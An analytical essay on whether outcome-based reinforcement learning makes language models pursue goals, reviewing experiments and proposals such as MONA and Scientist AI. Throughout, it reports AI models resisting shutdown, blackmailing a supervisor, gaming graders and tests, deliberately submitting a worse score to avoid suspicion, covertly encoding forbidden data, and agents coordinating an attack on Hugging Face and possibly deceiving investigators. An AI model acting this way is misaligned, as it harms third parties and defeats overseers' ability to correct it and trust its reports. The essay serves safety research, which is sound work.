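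Researchers have also looked for changes inside the models, with mixed results. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, planted errors in solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from a model's internal activity. The classifiers did about equally well at all 13 stages of training, so the model doesn't seem to have formed a clearer internal representation of mistakes. However, training raised its single-attempt accuracy only from 58.0% to 61.3%, and a longer run might have changed more. The share of problems solved within 256 attempts also rose slightly, from 94.5% to 96.9%, whereas Yue and colleagues would have predicted a fall.

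By contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of internal activity that had no measurable connection with reasoning early in training but had a clear one by the end. It interprets them as behaviours that training built from scratch. That may be right, but a pattern that the model rarely used early in training would also have been hard to detect, and new patterns do not necessarily amount to a new ability.

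### Counting the contribution in bits

Byrnes cites the studies by Yue, Karan and Venhoff and their colleagues to support his view that language models owe almost all of their capability to imitation. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he illustrates this view with what he calls a guess at how likely a model would be to produce a difficult proof after each stage of training.

We can convert his numbers to bits, as Hubinger and colleagues did for learned search. Each doubling of the chance of success counts as one bit, so a stage that raises that chance from $p_0$ to $p_1$ contributes $\log_2(p_1/p_0)$ bits.

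| Stage | Chance of success afterwards | Bits added |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | $10^{-50}$ | |
| Pretraining | 0.1% | 156 |
| Feedback from people or AI | 1% | 3 |
| Verifiable rewards | 30% | 5 |

By this count, pretraining accounts for 95% of the improvement and training with verifiable rewards for 3%. Byrnes sees this as a reason to think later training favours some of a model's existing patterns over others. He adds that later training changes the weights much less than pretraining does.

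The count is correct, but most of the 156 bits have little to do with proofs. A network with random weights produces gibberish, so pretraining gets credit for spelling, grammar and staying on the subject, and a longer proof would add to pretraining's share even if the mathematics were no harder. The last 5 bits would matter a lot to a user, because they turn a model that fails 99 times in 100 into one that succeeds almost a third of the time.

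Byrnes also chose a problem that the model can sometimes solve after pretraining. Suppose instead that its chance of success after pretraining is one in a trillion, and that outcome training that starts with easier problems eventually raises it to 30%. Outcome training would then contribute 38 bits, and no feasible number of attempts would have found the proof before that training. The dispute is about whether such cases exist, and we can't settle that from Byrnes's example.

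Small gains in reliability can also add up to what looks very much like a new ability. If a project has 100 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the project about 3 times in 100,000. If training raises the rate to 99%, the model completes it 37% of the time. The gain is only 0.14 bits per step, and a test of single steps would show a modest improvement, but the model can now finish work that it almost never finished before. The distinction between reliability and ability, fairly clear for a single mathematics problem, is much less useful for long tasks.

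Byrnes accepts that his rule of thumb may stop being true if training with verifiable rewards grows enough, and thinks we should then worry more about deception. A reader of *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* made the related point that reinforcement learning is a growing part of training and that studies of earlier models may soon lose their relevance. Most of the models in these studies have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and their training runs were short by commercial standards. The studies are therefore better evidence of what a modest amount of outcome training does than of the limits of what a large amount could do.

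### Open mathematical problems

Unsolved mathematical problems may only partly avoid these difficulties. Nobody could have written their solutions into the training text, so a language model that solves one has not copied an existing proof. But it may have combined known steps in a way that nobody had tried, and a base model might do the same in one attempt out of a million.

To find out whether outcome training enabled a model to produce a new proof, researchers would need to run the base model on the same problem, with the same supporting software and number of attempts. Outsiders usually can't do this for the strongest commercial models, because the developers don't release the base model or describe the training in enough detail. Without that comparison, they can't tell whether the proof resulted from better pretraining, outcome training, imitation of another model, or a search through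 thousands of unreported failed attempts.

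## Whether outcome training makes language models agentic beyond their tasks

Unlike AlphaZero, a language model has already learned about passwords, companies and people before outcome training begins. If that training makes the model more persistent in pursuing results, the persistence could carry over to situations very different from the training tasks.

There are three competing explanations for why a model misbehaves in new situations after outcome training. The model may have learned to pursue results in general, as the conversion view predicts, in which case it should overstep wherever this helps it finish. It may have learned only to get a high score from whatever grades its work, in which case it should change course once it believes that the grader rewards something else. Or training may have changed its character, so that it behaves like the sort of person who cheats. That change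 should depend on how the model understood the misbehaviour when it learned it.

### Cheating that spreads

Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment on this in November 2025. They used reinforcement learning on programming tasks with flaws that let a model earn a high score without solving the problem. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs*, models that learned to exploit the flaws also cooperated with malicious actors, reasoned about harmful goals and tried to subvert oversight. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* adds that the tasks came from Anthropic's own production training, and that three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training based on human feedback, and telling it that cheating was allowed.

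*Shallow Beliefs*, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, repeated the experiment with a public model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The researchers took 103 programming problems, made the tests incorrect, and hinted in the prompt at ways to cheat, such as writing the expected answers straight into the program. Then they looked for misbehaviour in three settings. In one, an automated auditor probed the model in conversation. In another, the model learned that its operators planned a new monitoring system, and had information it could use for blackmail to stop them. In the third, a trading assistant could gain a bigger role by framing a colleague for breaking the rules.

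The runs that learned to cheat ended with combined misbehaviour scores between 0.25 and 0.36, and the scores rose at about when the cheating began. Runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise. The researchers also trained copies on repaired problems that left no way to cheat, and these scored lower.

Those copies are the most informative part of the experiment because they also learned from rewards for results. Outcome training spread misbehaviour here only when the model learned to cheat. This is weak evidence against a simple version of the conversion view, because the runs lasted only 24 training steps on self-contained problems, and on that view agency spreads mainly from long and varied tasks.

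The spread doesn't require rewards either. Researchers first described emergent misalignment in models fine-tuned only to imitate insecure code, so a general drive for results can't be the whole explanation.

The effect also varies a lot. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), working at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce Anthropic's result in open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The models learned to cheat consistently, but only some models and runs showed wider misbehaviour, mostly in the tests about monitoring and framing a colleague.

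### Why permission makes a difference

Inoculation prompting means telling a model during training that its cheating is acceptable. The Redwood experiment added an instruction saying that the model's only goal was to pass the tests and that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. The model still learned to cheat, but its misbehaviour scores were very close to those of models that never learned to cheat.

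This supports Amodei's interpretation of Anthropic's experiment, that what a model learns from cheating depends on what the cheating implies about its character. Internet text presumably connects cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that cheats against its developers' wishes comes to resemble a bad character, while one that cheats with permission is just following instructions.

Redwood also tested this idea more directly. The researchers wrote about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who give consequentialist answers (in the moral philosopher's sense) to ethical questions. After they trained the model on these documents and then let it learn to cheat, it gave such answers far more often. Neither the documents alone nor learning to cheat without them had a comparable effect. The behavior the model picked up along with cheating depended on what it had read about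 cheats, which is hard to explain by goal pursuit.

But a developer can't simply rewrite the association between cheating and bad conduct in advance. After training on Redwood's documents presenting cheating as compatible with good behaviour, the model appeared to believe them. It spoke well of cheating and kept defending this opinion in debates. Yet once it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores reached 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents. Even before it received any rewards, the documents had made it behave somewhat worse in the monitoring test. The researchers suspect that the documents strengthened the association instead of breaking it. Whether or not they are right, the model's stated opinions about cheating predicted poorly how its behaviour would change.

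Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from giving the model permission to cheat. The average rate of misbehaviour was highest after a prompt that asked the model to cheat. But they agreed with a reader that the low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much from this part of their work.

Permitting bad behaviour during training may also hide misalignment that it seems to remove. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that learned from examples, not rewards. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation. It gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when a prompt asked it to put its answer in a Python template like those in the insecure code. Models trained with inoculation prompts had a similar weakness, as prompts that resembled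 the original permission could bring out the bad behaviour even if their meaning was the opposite.

The effect weakened but did not disappear when the models trained on their own answers or on examples that included reasoning, both of which are closer to how companies train with rewards. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn "conditional personas" that are switched on by particular cues. These models responded to formatting, whereas a model that pursued results in general would respond to opportunities to achieve them.

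### Models that follow the grader

A model that seeks a good score and one that seeks to do what its developers intended will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. To tell them apart, researchers have to make the two goals conflict. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this by changing what a model believed about its grader.

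Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of artificial documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers count the model as seeking reward if a copy does what its documents say the grader prefers.

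They applied the method to saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

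The late version often acknowledged the conflict in its reasoning. Before it read any documents, it already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so the documents about completion did not create the behaviour. The documents about honesty nearly stopped it, which suggests that the model had been keeping or breaking its word depending on what it predicted would score well.

A similar trend appeared across 14 programming evaluations involving trivial preferences, such as whether to use double quotation marks. As training continued, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers. Its behaviour changed much less when the documents described a disagreement between two parties that weren't graders, which suggests that the trend wasn't just the result of the model getting better at absorbing documents.

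Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

Turner warned that rewarding a network doesn't necessarily make it aim for reward. These results show that it can, at least in a run without safety training. They are the best evidence so far that outcome training produces narrow score-seeking, but they leave some doubt because the late version of o3 was also more capable, and might have been better at working out how to apply what it knew about graders. The study didn't include a copy that imitated o3's answers without earning rewards, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

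The method also doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues mention a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos in which a model obtained the correct answers without authorisation, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that only maximised its score on that task would not have done this, so this model seems to have considered how people would respond.

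### Tests for instrumental goals

If outcome training makes models pursue results in general, it should also make them more likely to seek means that help with many goals. He et al. (2025) built a test called InstrumentalEval to compare this tendency in models trained by reinforcement learning and other models. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the rewards, since the models also differ in size, data and safety training.

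Alparslan and colleagues avoided most of this problem by using InstrumentalEval to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its later training. GPT-4o rated the instrumental reasoning in each answer from 0 to 1, and answers rated 0.5 or higher counted as instrumental.

| Stage of training | Share of instrumental answers |
|---|---|
| After imitating worked examples | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
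| After 200 steps with verifiable rewards | 46.1% |
| After 800 steps | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

More than half of the early rise in instrumental answers came before training with verifiable rewards began, while the model was learning to favour some answers over others. Training with those rewards then seems to have raised the rate slightly and later lowered it by much more. Between the first stage and the last, the model stopped giving instrumental answers on 13 of the 76 tasks and started giving them on 3. The rate also fell in a larger, 32-billion-parameter version, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

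The fall is more certain than the peak. When Gemini 2.0 Flash rated the same answers, it agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of them at the end but only 55% at step 200. The average rating fell less than the table suggests, from 0.303 to 0.224. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, a short limit for a model that reasons at length, so if later versions reasoned for longer, they may have been cut off before they reached the substance of their answers.

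These results don't fit spreading agency or score-seeking especially well. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that long training with automatic checks may narrow a model's behaviour around the reasoning those checks reward. That seems plausible for mathematics and short programs, where seizing resources never helps. We can infer less from it about training on jobs that last for days, where extra access would often help. The test also measures what a model writes, and a model that writes about avoiding shutdown may not act to avoid it.

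*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* describes a different trend in an earlier study by Perez and colleagues (2023), who gave language models questionnaires and found that models with more training on human feedback tended to state a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. Training on human ratings may affect models differently from training on automatic checks, so "outcome training" could be too broad a category for a single answer.

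### Models that avoid shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at the nonprofit Palisade Research tested how thirteen leading models respond to attempts to shut them down. They gave each model a series of mathematics problems and warned it partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials when given a clearer instruction to shut down even if this interrupted its work. Its rate fell to 2% when the prompt gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

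Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that conflicting instructions could explain the results, since the models also had a task to finish. When they told three leading models exactly how to comply, by carrying on and asking for the next problem, the models stopped resisting shutdown. The resistance also disappeared when they explained that the shutdown would wipe the models and replace them with a more capable system.

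That last result is hard to reconcile with a desire to survive, since a model that wanted to survive should resist more once it learns that it faces deletion. The reply is less effective against Soares's prediction that systems good at long tasks would get around whatever interrupts them, including their operators, without any special interest in survival. A model that disables a shutdown script to finish its mathematics is doing this. The instructions explain why the model thought finishing mattered most, but it still persisted when interrupted. Clear instructions were enough to control this persistence in nearly every model.

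Thorstad adds that the experiment used a single task in which nobody could be harmed, and that most of the stubborn cases came from one of the thirteen models. The experiment also can't show what outcome training contributed, because nobody compared versions of the same model with more and less of that training.

Confusion over conflicting instructions is a weaker explanation for what models do in other tests. In one that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails that implied a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The model may have been protecting itself, or continuing the kind of story in which an AI uses such facts for blackmail.

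*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for inconsistent decisions. For example, a model might recommend replacing an outdated program with a better one, but oppose the same replacement when the model itself is the outdated program. Neither an ambiguous instruction nor a preference for finishing tasks would explain that difference.

Chess shows most clearly how language models differ from earlier game-playing systems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes an experiment in which language models played against Stockfish. Some occasionally changed the board position in their own favour, especially after being told in the prompt that they couldn't win by normal play. Chess programs never do this because they can consider only legal moves.

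### Systematic and random mistakes

A model that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in a consistent way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether models do so by giving them the same question many times and splitting their error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

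Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the correct answer is 100. A model that always says 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that says 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is correct, so its error-incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 100 and 120 scores 0.5.

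Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, software repairs and safety questions. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its error that was random. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this result, so the researchers also compared the longer half of the answers to each question with the shorter half. The longer answers were still much less coherent, though about equally accurate.

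Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, although the second trend was noisy. In another experiment, the researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curve. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which means they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to keep moving toward it.

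Hägele and colleagues expect advanced AI to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but to be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Their results fit neither spreading agency nor score-seeking and are a useful correction to the idea that a capable model must be a reliable optimiser.

Their conclusion doesn't follow as easily as it seems, because error-incoherence measures the share of error that is random, not the amount of random error. Suppose a larger model reduces total error from 10 to 2 while the random share rises from 50% to 80%. Its random error still falls from 5 to 1.6, so the model is less coherent by this definition but more dependable in practice.

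The tasks also had scoring rules that matched what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues say that systematic error could come to dominate if the training objective is wrong, and reward hacking is such a case. By the end of Redwood's experiment, the models that had learned to cheat did so almost 100% of the time, so their error was highly systematic.

Commercial incentives are another reason to expect more coherence. Random errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them, so developers who want agents to finish long projects have a strong reason to improve error correction. Averaging several attempts reduced these errors in the study. If Soares is right, better correction will make the agents better at returning to whatever target they have.

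### How fully models use their abilities

A model might also fail because it doesn't try very hard. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as how far a model uses the abilities it has toward the goal it was given:

$$GD = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi^*_c}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}$$

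$R_{\pi}$ is the model's result on the task, $R_{\pi_0}$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_{\pi^*_c}$ is the best result the model's abilities would allow. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over many attempts. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement was slightly wrong, so a careful builder would take several. Suppose that random choices give a tower of 15 cm on average, that the model measures well enough to reach 17.5 cm, and that it actually builds 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is then its actual gain over random choice (1.5 cm) divided by the gain it was capable of (2.5 cm), or 0.6. The researchers tested how well each model could measure in a separate task that involved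 only measuring.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. Most scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task, even if it then built the wrong tower. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that it should probably measure again, but continued without doing so. Encouragement in the prompt narrowed the gap somewhat but did not close it.

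The models ranked in a similar order across tasks, including one in which a tower kept falling and the model could give up or rebuild it. So goal-directedness may be a fairly general trait of a model, as the conversion view implies. But the study measured only effort toward goals in the prompt, and it left out reasoning models because they often made up the environment's replies. It therefore provides little evidence about the models with the most outcome training.

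Good behaviour also becomes weaker evidence of good goals as models improve, because a capable model with other goals may behave well to further them, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. The main outside account is the research nonprofit METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR staff members and a contractor for Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

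Investigators of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident found that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the program that scored them worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. One of the investigators, Greenblatt (2026), writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. This differs from the initial account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, which relied on OpenAI's own report and described the incident as a theft of answers.

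This fits narrow score-seeking better than a general desire for power. Ngo argued that an agent with a small enough goal has no use for a lot of power. But a test score, which looks like a small goal, gave these agents a reason to attack another company, because they thought they would find something useful there. A model that cares only about its score can be dangerous if it has enough skill and the score is hard to get honestly, as it was in this test, where some of the problems were impossible to solve.

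Some of the agents' behaviour doesn't fit the simplest kind of score-seeking. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that some agents gave up their success for the benefit of the group. One wrote "We should obey collective", hesitated, and then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail its task. The agents may have treated the score as a shared goal, or they may have acted like team members because their training data describes so many teams. At least one agent refused to join in and called the activity malicious, according to a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

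An incident like this shows that language models can be coherent enough to keep up a joint effort for several days, and that they may break out of a test to improve their results. It doesn't show why this happened, because there was no comparison group. The agents had learned from rewards, but they also had advanced hacking skills, impossible problems and a way to influence each other, and any of these might have been essential. We also can't estimate how common such behaviour is by counting incidents, because the count depends on how many agents are running and how closely people watch them.

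The evidence about motives is also weaker than it would be in an experiment. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. Mother Jones reports that the investigators could not rule out that the model had deceived them. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, said that the agents' reasoning often swayed the AI analysis. The Indian Express article *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* adds that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and limited it to one week of an episode that lasted about two months.

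METR has documented dozens of other incidents at the major AI companies. It wants the companies to keep systematic records and to investigate the most serious cases, including the agents' motives and how training produced them. A company could also run earlier versions of the same model through a copy of the original test. If only the later versions attacked outside systems, that would be evidence that the later training led to the attacks, though researchers would still have to check that the earlier versions were capable of them.

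## What limiting outcome-directed reasoning costs in capability

Developers could respond to incidents like the attack on Hugging Face by building systems that do less outcome-directed reasoning. Yudkowsky, writing on Arbital, expected this to be hard without making the systems less useful, because people want advanced AI largely for its ability to work out how to reach a result. He thought some attempts to remove that ability would face an unresolvable trade-off between safety and usefulness.

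He gives two examples. An oracle only answers questions, but many proposals for using one involve asking it for plans, which people then carry out. An imitator does what a particular person would do, but if that person plans, the imitator has to represent planning somewhere inside it. He also suspects that planning might reappear without being designed in, perhaps because a sufficiently capable system has to choose which thoughts to pursue. He concludes that the research is harder than building an AI "with all the consequentialist aspects taken out", but not that it is doomed.

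How much a restriction reduces capability should depend on which step it removes: generating options, predicting their results, evaluating those results, or carrying out the best option. The main proposals differ in which step they remove.

### Rewarding approved steps

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, change who does the evaluating. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for every reward that follows it. Under MONA, it gets credit only for its immediate reward and an overseer's approval:

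$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{j=i}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\, r_j \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r^I_i + r^A_i$$

The reward at step $j$ is $r_j$, the last step is $T$, and $\gamma$ sets the weight given to later rewards. The immediate reward for the action at step $i$ is $r^I_i$, and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how much the action will help with the rest of the task.

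Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough and trivial tests both earn a reward of 0.9, because the overseer checks only whether they are correct. The program then scores 0.6 on thorough tests and 1 on trivial ones. If later rewards count fully, ordinary training credits thorough tests with 1.5 and trivial ones with 1.9, so the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits both with 0.9, so the agent has no reason to make its later work easier.

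A MONA agent can still generate plans and predict what they would lead to, but it is no longer rewarded for choosing an action because of its distant results, unless the overseer also expects those results to be good. It still has an incentive to impress the overseer at each step, so MONA doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step.

Farquhar and colleagues tried this example with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, which they first told to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had something to improve. Ordinary training produced trivial tests and a high measured score, but the programs did badly on better tests that the model hadn't seen. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

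In the MONA paper's second environment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then used only the summary to accept or reject it. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality. It scored lower than the other model only because the other model used information that the designers had forbidden.

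The third environment is a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the rates from the original team's data and adds a version in which simple classifiers were trained to give the approval.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Did the task as intended |
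|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The large drop in performance in the last row may partly reflect short training, since the run lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Longer training might improve its performance, bring back the cheating, or both.

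When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the ideal approval, a completely short-sighted agent did the task less reliably. The agent did better when training let it look a few steps ahead, but it cheated again when it could look too far ahead.

### Why approval limits what an agent can learn

Farquhar and colleagues also prove that MONA can improve on imitation. Suppose the overseer rates each action by how well an expert would do if the expert took over afterwards. An agent that always picks the highest-rated action does at least as well as the expert. In Go, it would play the move that would be best if a grandmaster played the rest of the game.

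The same assumption is why MONA would probably make systems less capable. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a mistake to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who saw no use for the move would not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system trained with MONA would probably not find such moves, and they don't recommend the method for today's systems, whose cheating people can usually detect and correct.

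An overseer could try to improve the ratings by checking how actions turn out. If each round of approval reflected how well the improved agent did, the gains could build up, as they did for AlphaGo Zero. But this would bring back training on distant results. In the loan environment, the researchers based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary. The agent again learned to covertly encode nationality in its summaries, because this led the copy to the right answer.

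MONA therefore works best when people can recognise a good step in advance but can't measure the final result reliably. It should reduce capability most in tasks like Go, where it's easy to tell who won but hard to recognise a good move.

### Predicting without preferring

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system designed to make predictions without having preferences or taking actions. It has a world model that generates theories to explain data and a second component that answers questions with probabilities. They suggest using it to help scientists, check the actions of other AI systems and support research on safer AI. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues describe the aim as pursuing intelligence while limiting goal-directedness and affordances (the actions available to a system).

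A language model learns to continue text in which people lie or pursue their own interests, whereas Scientist AI would treat most text as a record of what somebody said. If a minister writes that a bank is safe, the system would learn that the minister wrote this, and treat whether the bank is safe as a separate question. It could then use the minister's motives to help explain the statement, and would have no reason to imitate them.

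Scientist AI, which the research organisation LawZero is developing, would learn from a fixed set of data, so its training would also never reward a prediction for its effects. If a developer instead published a system's forecasts of bank failures and kept whichever version turned out to be most accurate, that might be a version whose gloomy forecasts caused the failures by leading customers to withdraw their money. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* contrasts its system with today's assistants, which learn to "care" about the effects of what they write because developers train them to please users.

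The predictor can still predict the effects of its answers, and a separate program would use those predictions to decide which answers to release. The program would withhold an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit. For example, if the limit were 1, the program would withhold an answer that would raise the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, because the log-odds would rise by about 2.3. People would write the limit into code that others can inspect.

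Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a formal argument that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. They group possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective and prove that

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}}\, R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is an upper bound on how much training can multiply that share. If the share is at most one in a billion and training multiplies it by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

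The proof is simple once we accept that both numbers are small, but neither can be computed directly in practice. Bengio and colleagues expect the share to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. They illustrate this with 10,000 errors that each have a 1% chance of occurring. If the errors were independent, the probability that all of them occur would be $10^{-20{,}000}$. But a network's errors often have a common cause. A predictor that underestimates one kind of harm might make all 10,000 mistakes for the same reason. The illustration therefore relies on an independence assumption that the theorem doesn't need, and it makes the danger look more remote than the theorem can show.

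How much capability an AI loses when its outcome-directed reasoning is limited remains unsettled. The 2026 paper states what the program that labels the text must achieve but doesn't give a finished method, and its claims about accuracy assume enough data and computing power. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA, which LawZero said would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale.

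### Copying people and nothing else

An imitator predicts what a person would do, so it doesn't need to evaluate results by its own preferences. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced imitator would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would let everyone die if they did. Training pushes an imitator toward accurate imitation, and one that took control and let everyone die would be imitating people very badly.

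The main objection, from Yudkowsky, is that an imitator of planners contains planning, and the planning part might discover that the best way to reach its ends is to take control of people. Cohen and Hutter reply that an imitator needs to reproduce only the kind of planning that people do, which is often a bit lazy and never uses every resource in reach. They also distinguish computing a plan from carrying it out. To imitate someone organising the manufacture of computers, the planning part might work out which emails to send. The objection gives no reason to think that any part of the imitator would send emails that the person wouldn't have sent.

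Cohen and Hutter give a similar answer to the worry about choosing which thoughts to think. During training, these choices only affect a calculation, so the part of the imitator that makes them has no reason to learn that they could affect the outside world. Hubinger and colleagues' work suggests that a hidden planner might also imitate people well during training in order to act differently later. Cohen and Hutter respond that during training such a planner would only approve what the imitating part had already worked out. Training would tend to put the capacity the planner uses to better use, though they admit that this argument isn't conclusive.

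These replies are fairly convincing for a system that accurately imitates one person at a time, but less so for large numbers of imitators working together. Even if each copy does only what a competent person would do, a million fast copies that share everything they learn might do something no group of people has ever done. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that such advantages could make an imitator with ordinary human instincts for self-preservation dangerous. Cohen is also an author of that paper. The two positions are compatible if imitation is safe only when developers also limit how they use it.

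The argument also doesn't cover today's leading models. After training them to imitate examples, developers train them on outcomes, partly because a model can't easily get far beyond its examples by imitating them.

### Turning tools into agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that restrictions of this kind would be hard to maintain. A system that acts on its own is faster and cheaper than one that waits for a person. It can also learn better, because it can choose which data to collect and which experiments and calculations to run. Anyone with a useful tool therefore has a reason to turn it into an agent.

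Eric Drexler, a researcher known for his work on nanotechnology, disagreed in the 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*. He argued that developers could get the same capabilities without any single system needing to pursue a long-term goal of its own. They could use many AI services, each with a bounded task and limited time and resources. One service might design a bridge while another checks the design, and others might develop better services.

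Drexler's proposal keeps all four steps of outcome-directed reasoning but limits their scope. This should reduce capability less than removing a step would, because each service can still search for the best solution to its own task. However, the limits have to cover the actions a service can take as well as its task, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face also had a bounded task.

Bengio and colleagues discuss a version of Branwen's objection in their 2026 paper. They accept that a useful system may need to search databases, run experiments or use other software, but they propose leaving this to people, or to code that people write and inspect, while the predictor only supplies probabilities. They would let the predictor use other software to make its current answer more accurate, but never train it to influence the world through that software. This answers the claim that a predictor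 must become an agent to be useful, but someone still has to choose the goal of the surrounding code.

### When people carry out the plans

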